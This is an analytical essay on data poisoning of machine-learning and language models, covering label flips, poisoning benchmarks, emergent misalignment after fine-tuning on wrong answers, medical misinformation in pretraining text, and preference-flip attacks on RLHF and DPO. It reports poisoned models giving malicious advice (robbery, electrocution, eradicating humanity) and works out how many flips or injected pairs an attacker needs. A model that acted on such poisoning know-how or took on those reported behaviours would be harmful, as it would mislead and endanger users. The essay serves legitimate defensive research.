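Using the same poisoning rate does not make two experiments comparable if their datasets differ in size. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the training set. The success of the attacks changed a lot, with no consistent trend, and which of two attacks was more successful depended on the size of the training set. A study of a shared pool should give the number of poisoned examples and the size of each task's dataset, so that readers can work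 out the poisoning rate for each task and for the pool.

### Separating the causes of a loss

When an attacker flips 300 toxicity labels, the model loses 300 correct labels and learns from 300 wrong ones. A researcher can separate these two effects by training another model with the same 300 labels deleted. If toxicity accuracy is 80% with clean labels, 78% with the labels deleted and 60% with them flipped, then losing the correct labels accounts for two points of the damage and learning from the wrong ones accounts for the other 18. If a comment has labels for several tasks, the researcher should delete only its toxicity label, because removing the whole comment would also take data from the other tasks.

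Yu and colleagues ran this kind of control in their indoor-scene experiment, where they compared altering some of the images with removing them. The models labelled the parts of each scene and estimated depth and the angles of surfaces. The table shows errors for depth and surface angles, so lower is better for those two tasks.

| Share of images | Pixels correct (%), altered / removed | Depth error, altered / removed | Angle error, altered / removed |
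|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74.0 / 74.5 | 0.167 / 0.169 | 24.2 / 24.3 |
| 40% | 72.3 / 71.1 | 0.173 / 0.180 | 24.7 / 25.6 |
| 60% | 69.9 / 67.4 | 0.183 / 0.199 | 25.3 / 27.4 |
| 80% | 63.5 / 60.8 | 0.194 / 0.237 | 29.0 / 32.8 |

Altering 80% of the images lowered pixel accuracy by 11.5 points compared with clean data, but removing the same images lowered it by 14.2. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the models did better with the altered images than without them. Yu and colleagues treat the two sets of results as similar and conclude that models learn nothing from the altered images, but at 60% and 80% the images evidently still helped. Models trained on flipped labels might do worse in the same test, because those labels teach wrong answers.

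Deleting injected samples restores the clean dataset, so a more useful control adds the same number of ordinary comments. If 500 abusive comments about a neighbourhood harm the sentiment task as much as 500 ordinary toxicity examples do, the cause may be the larger share of toxicity data in the pool rather than the skew in the injected comments.

A researcher can also train the model without the corrupted task. Suppose sentiment accuracy is 90% with clean toxicity data and 88% with corrupted data. If accuracy is 87% without the toxicity task, the corrupted data still help sentiment predictions, but less than clean data would. If it is 89%, the corrupted data do harm, and the company would get better sentiment predictions by dropping the toxicity task.

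Researchers can measure how much damage passes through the shared layers by subtracting the loss in separately trained models from the loss in the joint one. The face-photograph experiment allows this comparison. The control matters most when the corruption changes inputs that several tasks use. If someone only flips toxicity labels, a separate sentiment model is not trained on them, so any change in its score must be due to chance.

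Finally, an experiment in which the attacker chooses which labels to flip needs a comparison with random flips at the same rate, preferably from several draws. The random flips should also go in the same direction. If the attacker only relabels toxic comments as harmless, the random flips should do the same, because flipping only one class moves the model's cut-off no matter which comments are flipped. Otherwise, the comparison would overstate the damage caused by the attacker's choice of examples.

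### Wrong labels in the test set

All these measures assume the test labels are right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers examined each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the MNIST digits to 10.12% for a collection of quick drawings. The average is a minimum because nobody checked the examples the algorithm did not flag.

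The two sentiment datasets had label error rates of 2.90% (IMDB film reviews) and 3.90% (Amazon reviews). Many of these labels are doubtful rather than plainly wrong. Of the 725 errors in the IMDB test set, a majority of workers chose the opposite label in only 173 cases and reached no majority in the rest.

If a share t of the test labels in a two-way task is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy A appears to have accuracy

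measured accuracy = t + (1 − 2t) × A

If a fraction t of the labels is wrong, every measured drop is (1 − 2t) times the true drop. With 3.9% wrong labels, a true drop of 20 points is measured as 18.4 points, which is a tolerable error.

Test labels that are wrong in the same way as the training labels are much more dangerous. Suppose an attacker corrupts the company's pool before it is split into training and test data, and the test set contains 40 harmless comments about the neighbourhood, 21 of them marked toxic. A clean model that correctly calls all 40 harmless would match only 19 labels and score 47.5%, while a poisoned model that wrongly calls them all toxic would score higher, at 52.5%. To avoid this, the company needs to take test comments from outside the pool or have careful people relabel the ones it has.

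Northcutt and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with ordinary labelling errors. On mislabelled test pictures, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and the correct labels less often. Correcting the errors did not change how models ranked on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, or on CIFAR-10. But on ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if originally mislabelled pictures made up just 6% more of the test set. A company with noisy data could therefore pick the worse of two models by trusting its test scores.

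### From one benchmark to several

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had tested poisoning attacks under such different conditions that the published success rates were hard to compare. They recreated four attacks that make an image classifier misclassify one chosen picture, or any picture with a trigger. Under conditions close to those of the original studies, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. When training included routine random crops and flips of the images, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Some of the original experiments had also used only one pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes, and success depended strongly on the pair. The benchmark therefore draws its targets at random and, in most tests, averages 100 trials. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images,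 five of six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sixth succeeded 26% of the time.

The benchmark covers only image classifiers and leaves out attacks that lower overall accuracy. Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps, each for a particular kind of attack. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes APBench, which covers availability attacks with 11 attack methods, eight defences and four ways of varying the training images. *PoisonBench* covers preference data, and Fu and colleagues compare each poisoned model with one trained in the same way on clean data, which is the right baseline. But one part of the benchmark tests attacks that plant brand or political names in a model's answers. Its score for normal behaviour depends only on how often a name appears without the trigger, so a model could become much worse at translation and still get a perfect score.

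*PoisonForge* comes closest to measuring damage across tasks. Its attacker poisons one writing task, and the benchmark tests the model on 50 other tasks that were absent from training. The spillover rate is the share of answers to those tasks that contain the planted content. It averaged 0.47% over 12 models, but one model averaged 1.38%, and the rate reached 6.6% in individual settings. Like the score in *PoisonBench*, the spillover rate measures only planted content, not lost quality.

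*PoisonForge* checks general ability with three standard multiple-choice tests. Scores changed by 1.0 point on average and never by more than 3.4. These changes are relative to the model before any fine-tuning, so they combine the effect of the poison with that of 1,000 harmless examples, and the two could partly cancel. Comparison with a model fine-tuned on the harmless examples alone would have separated the two effects.

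Of the 65 studies of language-model poisoning in the review by Fendley and colleagues, 20 dealt with persistence across tasks, 23 with persistence after further fine-tuning and 35 with defences, with some studies counted in more than one category. Persistence across tasks means that an attack still succeeds when someone uses the poisoned model for a different task. Much of this work concerns triggers, which ordinary test data would not contain, so the 20 studies do not all measure lost accuracy in other tasks. The review includes a measure of performance on clean data, but defines it as average performance on the poisoned task.

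## Wrong answers in the data used to fine-tune language models

Suppose the company replaces its comment model with a language model and writes every task as text. Each training example then consists of an instruction ("Is this comment abusive? Answer yes or no"), the comment and an answer. Sentiment, topic, translation and medical advice tasks all take this form, so a developer can put their examples in one file and train on all of them.

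### Answers as labels

The model writes an answer one token at a time, and training minimises

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the recorded answer, p₂ the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. If the whole answer is "yes", there is only one term, and writing "no" instead is a label flip in the strict sense. If the answer is a paragraph, the counterpart of a flip is a wrong paragraph. The framework of Fendley and colleagues covers both cases. It describes an attack by what it does to the input and what it does to the label, and allows for an "identity trigger", which leaves the input as it was. The attacker then changes only the answer and expects the model to misbehave on ordinary questions.

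Unlike a flipped label, a wrong paragraph consists mostly of tokens that are fine. In "water boils at 50 °C at sea level", only the number is wrong, so a model trained on such sentences still learns fluent English. A paragraph also carries hints about its writer that a wrong "no" lacks. For example, a page of advice against ever seeing a doctor resembles what a crank or a con man might write.

Unlike the company's old model, a language model usually has no separate output part for each task. The same weights produce every token, so a wrong answer about toxicity adjusts weights that the model also uses for translation. Only the wording of the instruction separates the tasks. A large model can learn to answer one kind of instruction badly and the rest well, but it takes experiments to show whether it does.

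### How many wrong answers GPT-4o tolerated

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly, each time on 6,000 examples from one of four domains: code, finance, health or law. The share of correct answers ranged from 10% to 90% across the training sets. The rest were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in code, where all the errors were obvious. They trained each of the 35 combinations of domain, error type and share of correct answers with three random seeds. A language model graded each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 new questions from the same domain, on a scale from excellent to dangerous. Questions unrelated to the domain tested whether the model had become malicious.

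The study is inconsistent about the effects of incorrect data. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance" but not moral alignment. In the conclusion, both drop dramatically at 10%. The results section describes the effects of 10–25% incorrect data on both as "insignificant".

The detailed grades mostly support the results section. This table gives the percentage of answers graded poor or dangerous. The first column of figures is for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

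| Domain | Errors | No fine-tuning | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Obvious | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 49 |
| Finance | Obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 85 |
| | Subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 67 |
| Health | Obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 56 | 77 |
| | Subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| Law | Obvious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 90 |
| | Subtle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 85 |

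With up to 25% of the answers wrong, no model is more than one point worse than GPT-4o was before fine-tuning. Serious damage starts somewhere between 50% and 75% wrong answers.

The word "dramatic" may refer to the drop in answers graded excellent, the top grade. With obvious errors in only 10% of the training answers, the share of excellent answers fell from 89% to 16% in finance and from 78% to 9% in law. More errors hardly lowered it further. In finance it was 14% with 25% of the training answers wrong and 17% with 50% wrong. If the errors were responsible, the decline should have continued. Fine-tuning itself is a likelier cause, perhaps because it taught the model to write shorter or plainer answers. Ouyang and colleagues didn't check this by fine-tuning on entirely correct answers. The points marked 100% correct in their graphs are the original GPT-4o.

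The models' answers to the unrelated questions followed a similar pattern. For models trained on finance or law, the judge rated no answers as evil when half or fewer of the training answers were wrong. When 90% were wrong, it rated between 22.5% and 46.5% as evil. One of the finance models recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. The judge rated none of the code models' answers as evil at any proportion of wrong training answers. The health figures are unusable because the health table repeats the finance results.

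These numbers are less precise than they look. The rows for subtle errors in finance and health add up to about 50 answers instead of 100, and the tables don't show how much the results vary between seeds. Even zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

The testing method probably also hid some damage. Ouyang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most probable token at each step. A model that had learned to give a wrong answer a probability of one quarter would then still output the right one, much as the correct label stays in the majority when fewer than half the labels are randomly flipped. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so their users might see more of the errors.

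### From bad code to bad advice

The questions about conduct go back to an experiment that Betley and others reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). When training on one narrow kind of bad answer leads to bad conduct on unrelated questions, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

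In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with code and then tried eight other domains, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each domain, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning, they asked the models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

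Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting as its first three. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The grading could partly explain this difference, because it excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

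Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. For code, it took 75%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ouyang and colleagues, who saw no evil answers in finance or law even when half of the training answers were subtly wrong. The figures come from different domains, since Ouyang and colleagues have no usable ones for health, and testing at temperature 0 may explain some of the gap. Either way, developers have no single threshold below which a share of wrong answers is safe. Wang and colleagues warn that their 25% is not a lower bound, since attacks that use triggers need far fewer examples.

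More recent work has repeated the result on other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that misalignment appeared in every model and domain tested, at rates between 16.67% and 35%, but was rare after training on good answers.

### Lost skill and changed conduct

A model trained on wrong answers might lose knowledge, or it might keep the knowledge and behave differently, just as someone who tells you to pour water on burning oil may not know better or may wish you harm. Most tests of emergent misalignment can't distinguish these two effects on the model, which is a large part of why Domingues and colleagues built a new test.

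They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. Any item on the same subject as the training data was left out, so that a model trained on insecure code would not count as misaligned for writing malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. They express each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

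shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.5. The table gives averages over all 13 datasets. "Skill" is the mean change in score, in percentage points, on tests of science, arithmetic and instruction following.

| Model | All behaviours | Dangerous content | Abuse | Deception | Skill | Coherent answers |
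|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.311 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.178 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.173 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.162 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.191 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
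| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B shows the clearest change in behavior. Its skill score fell by less than two points, yet it produced far more dangerous and abusive content. Lost knowledge doesn't explain the abuse. The control models hardly changed, so the wrong answers caused the change, not fine-tuning itself.

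Deception is harder to interpret because Domingues and colleagues score it against a reference answer, so a model that has only become less accurate can look deceptive. The models also had deception rates of 46% to 70% before any fine-tuning, which leaves little room to get worse and makes moderate increases look large. I therefore put little weight on the deception score of 0.425 for Gemma-4-31B, whose other scores barely changed.

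Ministral has both the largest shift and the largest loss of skill, so that loss may explain some of its bad answers. Domingues and colleagues score only coherent answers, and Qwen3-8B's share of these fell by 26.5 points after fine-tuning, so its scores rest on a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the training method more than the model, because they trained a small set of added weights that leaves much of this model's unusual architecture unchanged.

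The older eight-question test can miss changes altogether. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of zero on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Ouyang and colleagues may have missed similar changes where they found zeros for code.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each corresponding to a direction in that activity. From 2.1 million features they picked 1,000 that had become more active after training on wrong answers. They then added each one to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from misaligned models to see whether they improved. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds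 to quotations from morally questionable characters.

On their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, the huge collection of writing it is trained on first. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because the model then assigns the training data a higher probability. Those characters have other bad habits, which then also appear across the model's other tasks.

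A toy calculation shows how this could produce a threshold. Suppose the model starts as a mixture of 99% careful adviser, who gets 1% of questions wrong, and 1% reckless adviser, who gets 90% wrong. Each wrong answer in the data multiplies the odds of the reckless adviser by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1. These effects balance when 34% of the answers are wrong. If the careful adviser gets 10% wrong, the balance point rises to 50%, so mistakes that an honest person might make should do less harm. However, real training doesn't update odds exactly this way, and subtle errors in the OpenAI experiments were at least as harmful as obvious ones.

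The feature might also be a by-product of misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this objection by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random directions. The toxic persona also became more active in Wang and colleagues' mixtures when only 5% of the answers were wrong, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment.

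*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an alternative explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. This cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests. But the two explanations are compatible. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew stronger, while those for refusal, empathetic language and responding to a crisis grew weaker.

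Other researchers point to the intent implied by the data. Insecure code given without warning suggests someone who wants to do harm, so the same code should have less effect if the user asks for it to teach a security class. Others point to the training process. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Soligo and others showing that a broad change of persona is an easier solution for the model than a fault confined to one subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fit the bad data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also partly predict how a model would do on individual questions from its internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, which suggests that earlier training shapes where the damage appears.

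Domingues and colleagues observe that each explanation is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so the existing results are not enough to choose between them.

### Correct answers to the other tasks

Most of these experiments train on bad answers from a single domain. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that Minder and others consider this an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless data. Their objection matters for training data shared by several tasks, because the bad answers would be mixed with correct answers to other tasks.

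The correct answers for the other tasks ought to limit the spread of wrong answers to those tasks. If the company's toxicity answers are all wrong and its sentiment and topic answers are right, a model that becomes reckless on every task will fit the toxicity data better but the other data worse. The model may fit the whole dataset best by giving wrong answers only when the instruction mentions abuse. Toxicity detection would then suffer as much as it would without the correct answers, and the other tasks very little.

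Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this, although they trained on the good data after the bad data instead of mixing the two. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four correct examples in each. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice, so good answers in an unrelated domain also removed nearly all of the broad misconduct. But after longer training, the model that had received health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that had received secure code.

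A direct test would put wrong answers into one task of an instruction mixture, keep the answers in the other tasks correct, and score every task. Both GPT-4o studies instead mixed right and wrong answers from the same domain. The April 2026 noise study apparently trained its tasks separately, and *PoisonForge* checks only for planted content.

### False articles in pretraining text

Wrong information can also enter earlier, in the pretraining text. This is closer to biased sample injection than to label flipping, since the attacker adds whole documents and there are no separate answers to change. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this by training small language models from scratch on The Pile, a public text collection, after replacing some of its text with false medical articles.

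Their first models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from the false articles. In later experiments they used much lower rates. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. That took about 2,000 articles. The wording doesn't make clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* repeats the figure without clarifying this.

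To measure harm, the researchers had the models continue short openings, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "risks" or "treatment", and reviewed hundreds of the results by hand. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% poisoning rate. This percentage means little without the error rate of a clean model, because small models make medical mistakes anyway. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles had not targeted, which would be indirect damage within one field.

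The 0.001% rate is a share of all text on all subjects, so it can't be compared directly with the thresholds of 25% and more for GPT-4o. If text about vaccines made up 0.01% of the collection, or 10 million tokens, adding one million false tokens would bring their share of the vaccine text to about 9%. According to the paper's supplement, some concepts, such as the names of specific medicines, are much rarer in The Pile than depression or strokes, so an attacker could supply a large share of the text about them with fewer articles. The studies also measured different outcomes. Alber and colleagues looked for an increase in harmful statements about medicine, while the GPT-4o experiments tested for malice in answers to unrelated questions.

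*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Alber and colleagues used two general tests of language and common sense and several medical ones, including MedQA, whose English test set has 1,273 exam questions. If ten of those concerned vaccines and the poisoning made a model get all ten wrong, its score would fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. In most of the benchmarks, a model also chooses among given answers, and in one it supplies only the last word of a passage, whereas the harm appeared in longer text that the model wrote freely.

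## Flipped preferences in the data used to align language models

Many requests, such as a customer's complaint about a lamp that arrived late, have more than one acceptable answer, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore also train language models on preference data. Each example contains a request, two answers and a label marking which answer a person preferred. An attacker flips the label by swapping the preferred and rejected answers without changing the text of either.

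### One set of judgements for every request

The company's preference data might include pairs about late deliveries, translations, summaries and abusive messages. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company would first use all of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that

chance that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

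Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. The company then trains its language model to write answers that score highly while staying close to a reference model, usually the version it started with. Since the same reward model scores both translations and refund letters, a false preference about translations can change the scores of refund letters.

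Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For each pair, it calculates a margin m and a logistic loss:

m = β × [log(P(preferred) ÷ P_ref(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) ÷ P_ref(rejected))]

loss = log(1 + e^−m)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer, P_ref is the probability the reference model assigns to it, and β controls how close training keeps the model to the reference. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Here too, every pair updates the same model, whatever the request was about.

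### A flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what a flip does to DPO in a log-linear model. Such a model describes each answer by a fixed list of features, ψ, and gives it a probability proportional to e^(ψ·θ), where θ stands for the adjustable settings. If D is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, the margin becomes

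m = β × D·(θ − θ_ref)

Flipping the label reverses the sign of m, so the loss changes from log(1 + e^−m) to log(1 + e^m). The difference between them is simple:

log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^−m) = m

A flip therefore adds m to the total loss. Because m is linear in θ, the flip shifts the gradient by βD for every value of θ.

The same result follows from the pull of each label. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the true preference. The correct label pulls the model towards the preferred answer with strength 1 − p, and the flipped label pulls it towards the other answer with strength p. If p is 0.5, the flip replaces a pull of 0.5 towards the preferred answer with a pull of 0.5 towards the other. If p is 0.9, it replaces 0.1 with 0.9. In both cases, the total change is 1, multiplied by βD.

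An attacker who knows the features can calculate each flip's effect on the gradient before training begins and add up the effects of several flips. Flips that shift the gradient in the same direction reinforce each other, and flips that shift it in opposite directions cancel. How far the parameters move also depends on how strongly the rest of the data constrains them.

The dot product of two pairs' D vectors measures how much a flip on one kind of request affects another, as the dot product of gradients does for two tasks that share layers. If people preferred the politer answer in both a translation pair and a refund pair, flipping the translation pair also weakens the model's preference for polite refund letters. If the two pairs differ in unrelated features, the dot product is near zero and the flip has almost no direct effect on refunds.

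In a full neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount usually changes as the network trains. Yang and colleagues also show that flips have a fixed effect on a linear reward model. This result doesn't establish how flips affect the final language model, because reinforcement learning comes after the reward model is trained.

### How many flips an attacker needs

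Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular target settings. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so the flips must cancel the gradient g that the clean data have at the target. The theory assumes that no feature list is longer than 1. D can then be no longer than 2, and each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. This gives a lower bound:

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ ÷ (2β)

Here ‖g‖ is the norm, or length, of g. If the norm is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 flips. An attacker who can tolerate a leftover gradient of length 2 needs at least 90.

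A hundred flips are enough only if every shift has the maximum length and points in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues give another limit that takes the directions into account. If B is the length of the longest shift and c is the largest cosine between any two shifts, ignoring its sign, then K flips cannot succeed when

‖g‖² > B² × (K + c × K × (K − 1))

With the same numbers, B is 0.2. The attacker needs at least 199 flips if c is 0.25, and at least 10,000 if all the shifts are at right angles.

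Even many flips may not reach the target, because the attacker can only combine shifts that exist in the data. For example, if the two answers in every pair are equally polite, no set of flips can shift the gradient along the politeness feature.

A smaller β weakens each flip, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker may need more flips to cancel a given gradient g. But the clean data's gradient also depends on β, so a developer can't rely on a lower β for protection. More data of the same kind doesn't clearly help either. Because g is a sum over pairs, doubling the data roughly doubles both g and the minimum number of flips, while the minimum share of flipped labels stays about the same.

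Finding the smallest set of flips that makes an attack succeed is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is weak protection, because a fast approximate method may work well on the data an attacker has.

### Tests on Stanford Human Preferences

Yang and colleagues tested two approximate methods for finding which preference pairs to flip to produce a target gradient. They used Stanford Human Preferences, a public preference dataset, with features from a frozen language model, DistilBERT. From 50 pairs, they picked 7 at random and set the target gradient to what flipping those 7 would produce. In a direct comparison, both methods found exactly the right 7, one in 0.69 seconds and the other in 0.00014 seconds.

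They then retrained the model on the flipped data and measured its distance from a model trained on clean data. The distance is zero if two models give every answer the same probability. The measured distance was about 0.224, compared with about 0.012 between attacked models and their intended targets, so the flips changed what the model learned.

These results don't show that an attacker can make a model behave in a chosen way. The researchers built each target from real flips, so a solution always existed, and they didn't require the target to be harmful. Seven flips in 50 pairs is also a poisoning rate of 14%. The 0.012 distance to the target is weak evidence that the search succeeded, because the distance hardly changed even when the method chose the wrong pairs. Yang and colleagues explain that with so little data, different sets of flips can produce similar models.

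In a larger test, with 10 flips among 401 pairs, the faster method found more of the chosen flips when the pairs' shifts were less alike (largest cosine 0.263) than when they were more alike (0.807). Similar shifts can let an attacker cause a large change with fewer flips, but they also make this method more likely to pick the wrong pair.

The real features violated the theory's assumption about length. In the 50-pair test, β was 1, so no shift should have been longer than 2, but the longest was 3.47. For those features, the divisor in the lower bound has to be 3.47 instead of 2, which allows an attack with fewer flips.

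### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

An attacker can also inject new preference pairs. Yang and colleagues cite Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, as showing that the number of pairs the attacker must add grows linearly with the original dataset. The theorems support only half of this. They show that a number of added pairs that grows linearly with the dataset is enough to reach the target. For the number an attacker needs, Nika and colleagues prove a different bound for DPO:

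added pairs ≥ 2 × ⌈(λ ÷ 2ξ) × (d − t)²⌉ − existing pairs

The brackets mean rounding up, λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the settings near the reference, and ξ is about 0.28. The distance from the reference settings to the target is d, and the attacker's tolerance is t. If λ is 1, d is 10 and t is 0, the right-hand side is 360 minus the number of existing pairs. With 100 existing pairs, the attacker must add at least 260. With 1,000, the bound is negative and puts no constraint on the attacker, a limitation that Nika and colleagues acknowledge for large datasets.

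The claim of linear growth probably still holds for log-linear DPO, because the reasoning behind the flip bound also applies to added pairs. Each added pair contributes a gradient of norm less than 2β, so the attacker needs more than ‖g‖ ÷ (2β) pairs, and g grows with the clean data unless those data already favour the target. The minimum number of flips grows for the same reason, so this weakness is not specific to injection.

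As with ordinary labels, adding a pair with the wrong label has less effect than flipping an existing pair. Suppose the target model should prefer the wrong answer with probability 0.8. At that probability, an added pair with the wrong label pulls with a force of only 0.2, while flipping an existing pair changes the pull by 1, so one flip has the same effect as five additions.

An attacker who injects pairs is not limited to those already in the data. Nika and colleagues assume the attacker can write two answers with any desired difference in features and add the same pair many times. Such an attacker could reach targets that no set of flips can, but writing real text that produces the chosen features may be much harder than the theory assumes.

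Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. This conclusion relies on the same lower bound, so it is weak evidence about large preference datasets.

### Flips confined to one topic

Reward models and language models built on neural networks don't meet the conditions of these theorems, so experiments are needed to find out whether false preferences spread between topics. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, flipped labels on a single topic. Their attacker controls the software that a developer uses for RLHF. The software looks for pairs that involve hate speech, swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of them, and leaves the other pairs unchanged.

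The researchers used 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A classifier marked 25% of the pairs as hate speech. They trained two small reward models, one based on DistilBERT and one on GPT-2. The table shows how often each model matched the human preferences in the HH-RLHF test set.

| Hate-speech pairs flipped | Poisoning rate, all pairs | DistilBERT (%) | GPT-2 (%) |
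|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7 | 66.0 |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.9 | 63.0 |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1 | 63.4 |

Guessing would score 50%, so even the models trained on clean data were not very accurate. DistilBERT lost 6.7 points, which is more than two-fifths of its original lead over guessing.

The main results don't give separate scores for the topics the attacker didn't target, so we can't tell from them whether the damage spread. Damage to the hate-speech pairs alone could explain the loss. If those pairs also make up 25% of the test set, a 27-point fall on them, from about 66% to 39%, would produce the overall fall of 6.7 points. A reward model that completely reversed its judgements on hate speech would score about 34% on those pairs.

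Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to fine-tune three versions of GPT-2, with 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored the models' answers with the clean reward model. Flipping only a quarter of the hate-speech pairs noticeably changed the distribution of scores, and larger attacks tended to lower the scores. But they chose evaluation examples relevant to hate speech, so this experiment doesn't test untouched topics either. Their statement that other tasks remain unchanged means that the software doesn't interfere with users who have other aims, not that an attacked model still does well on other topics.

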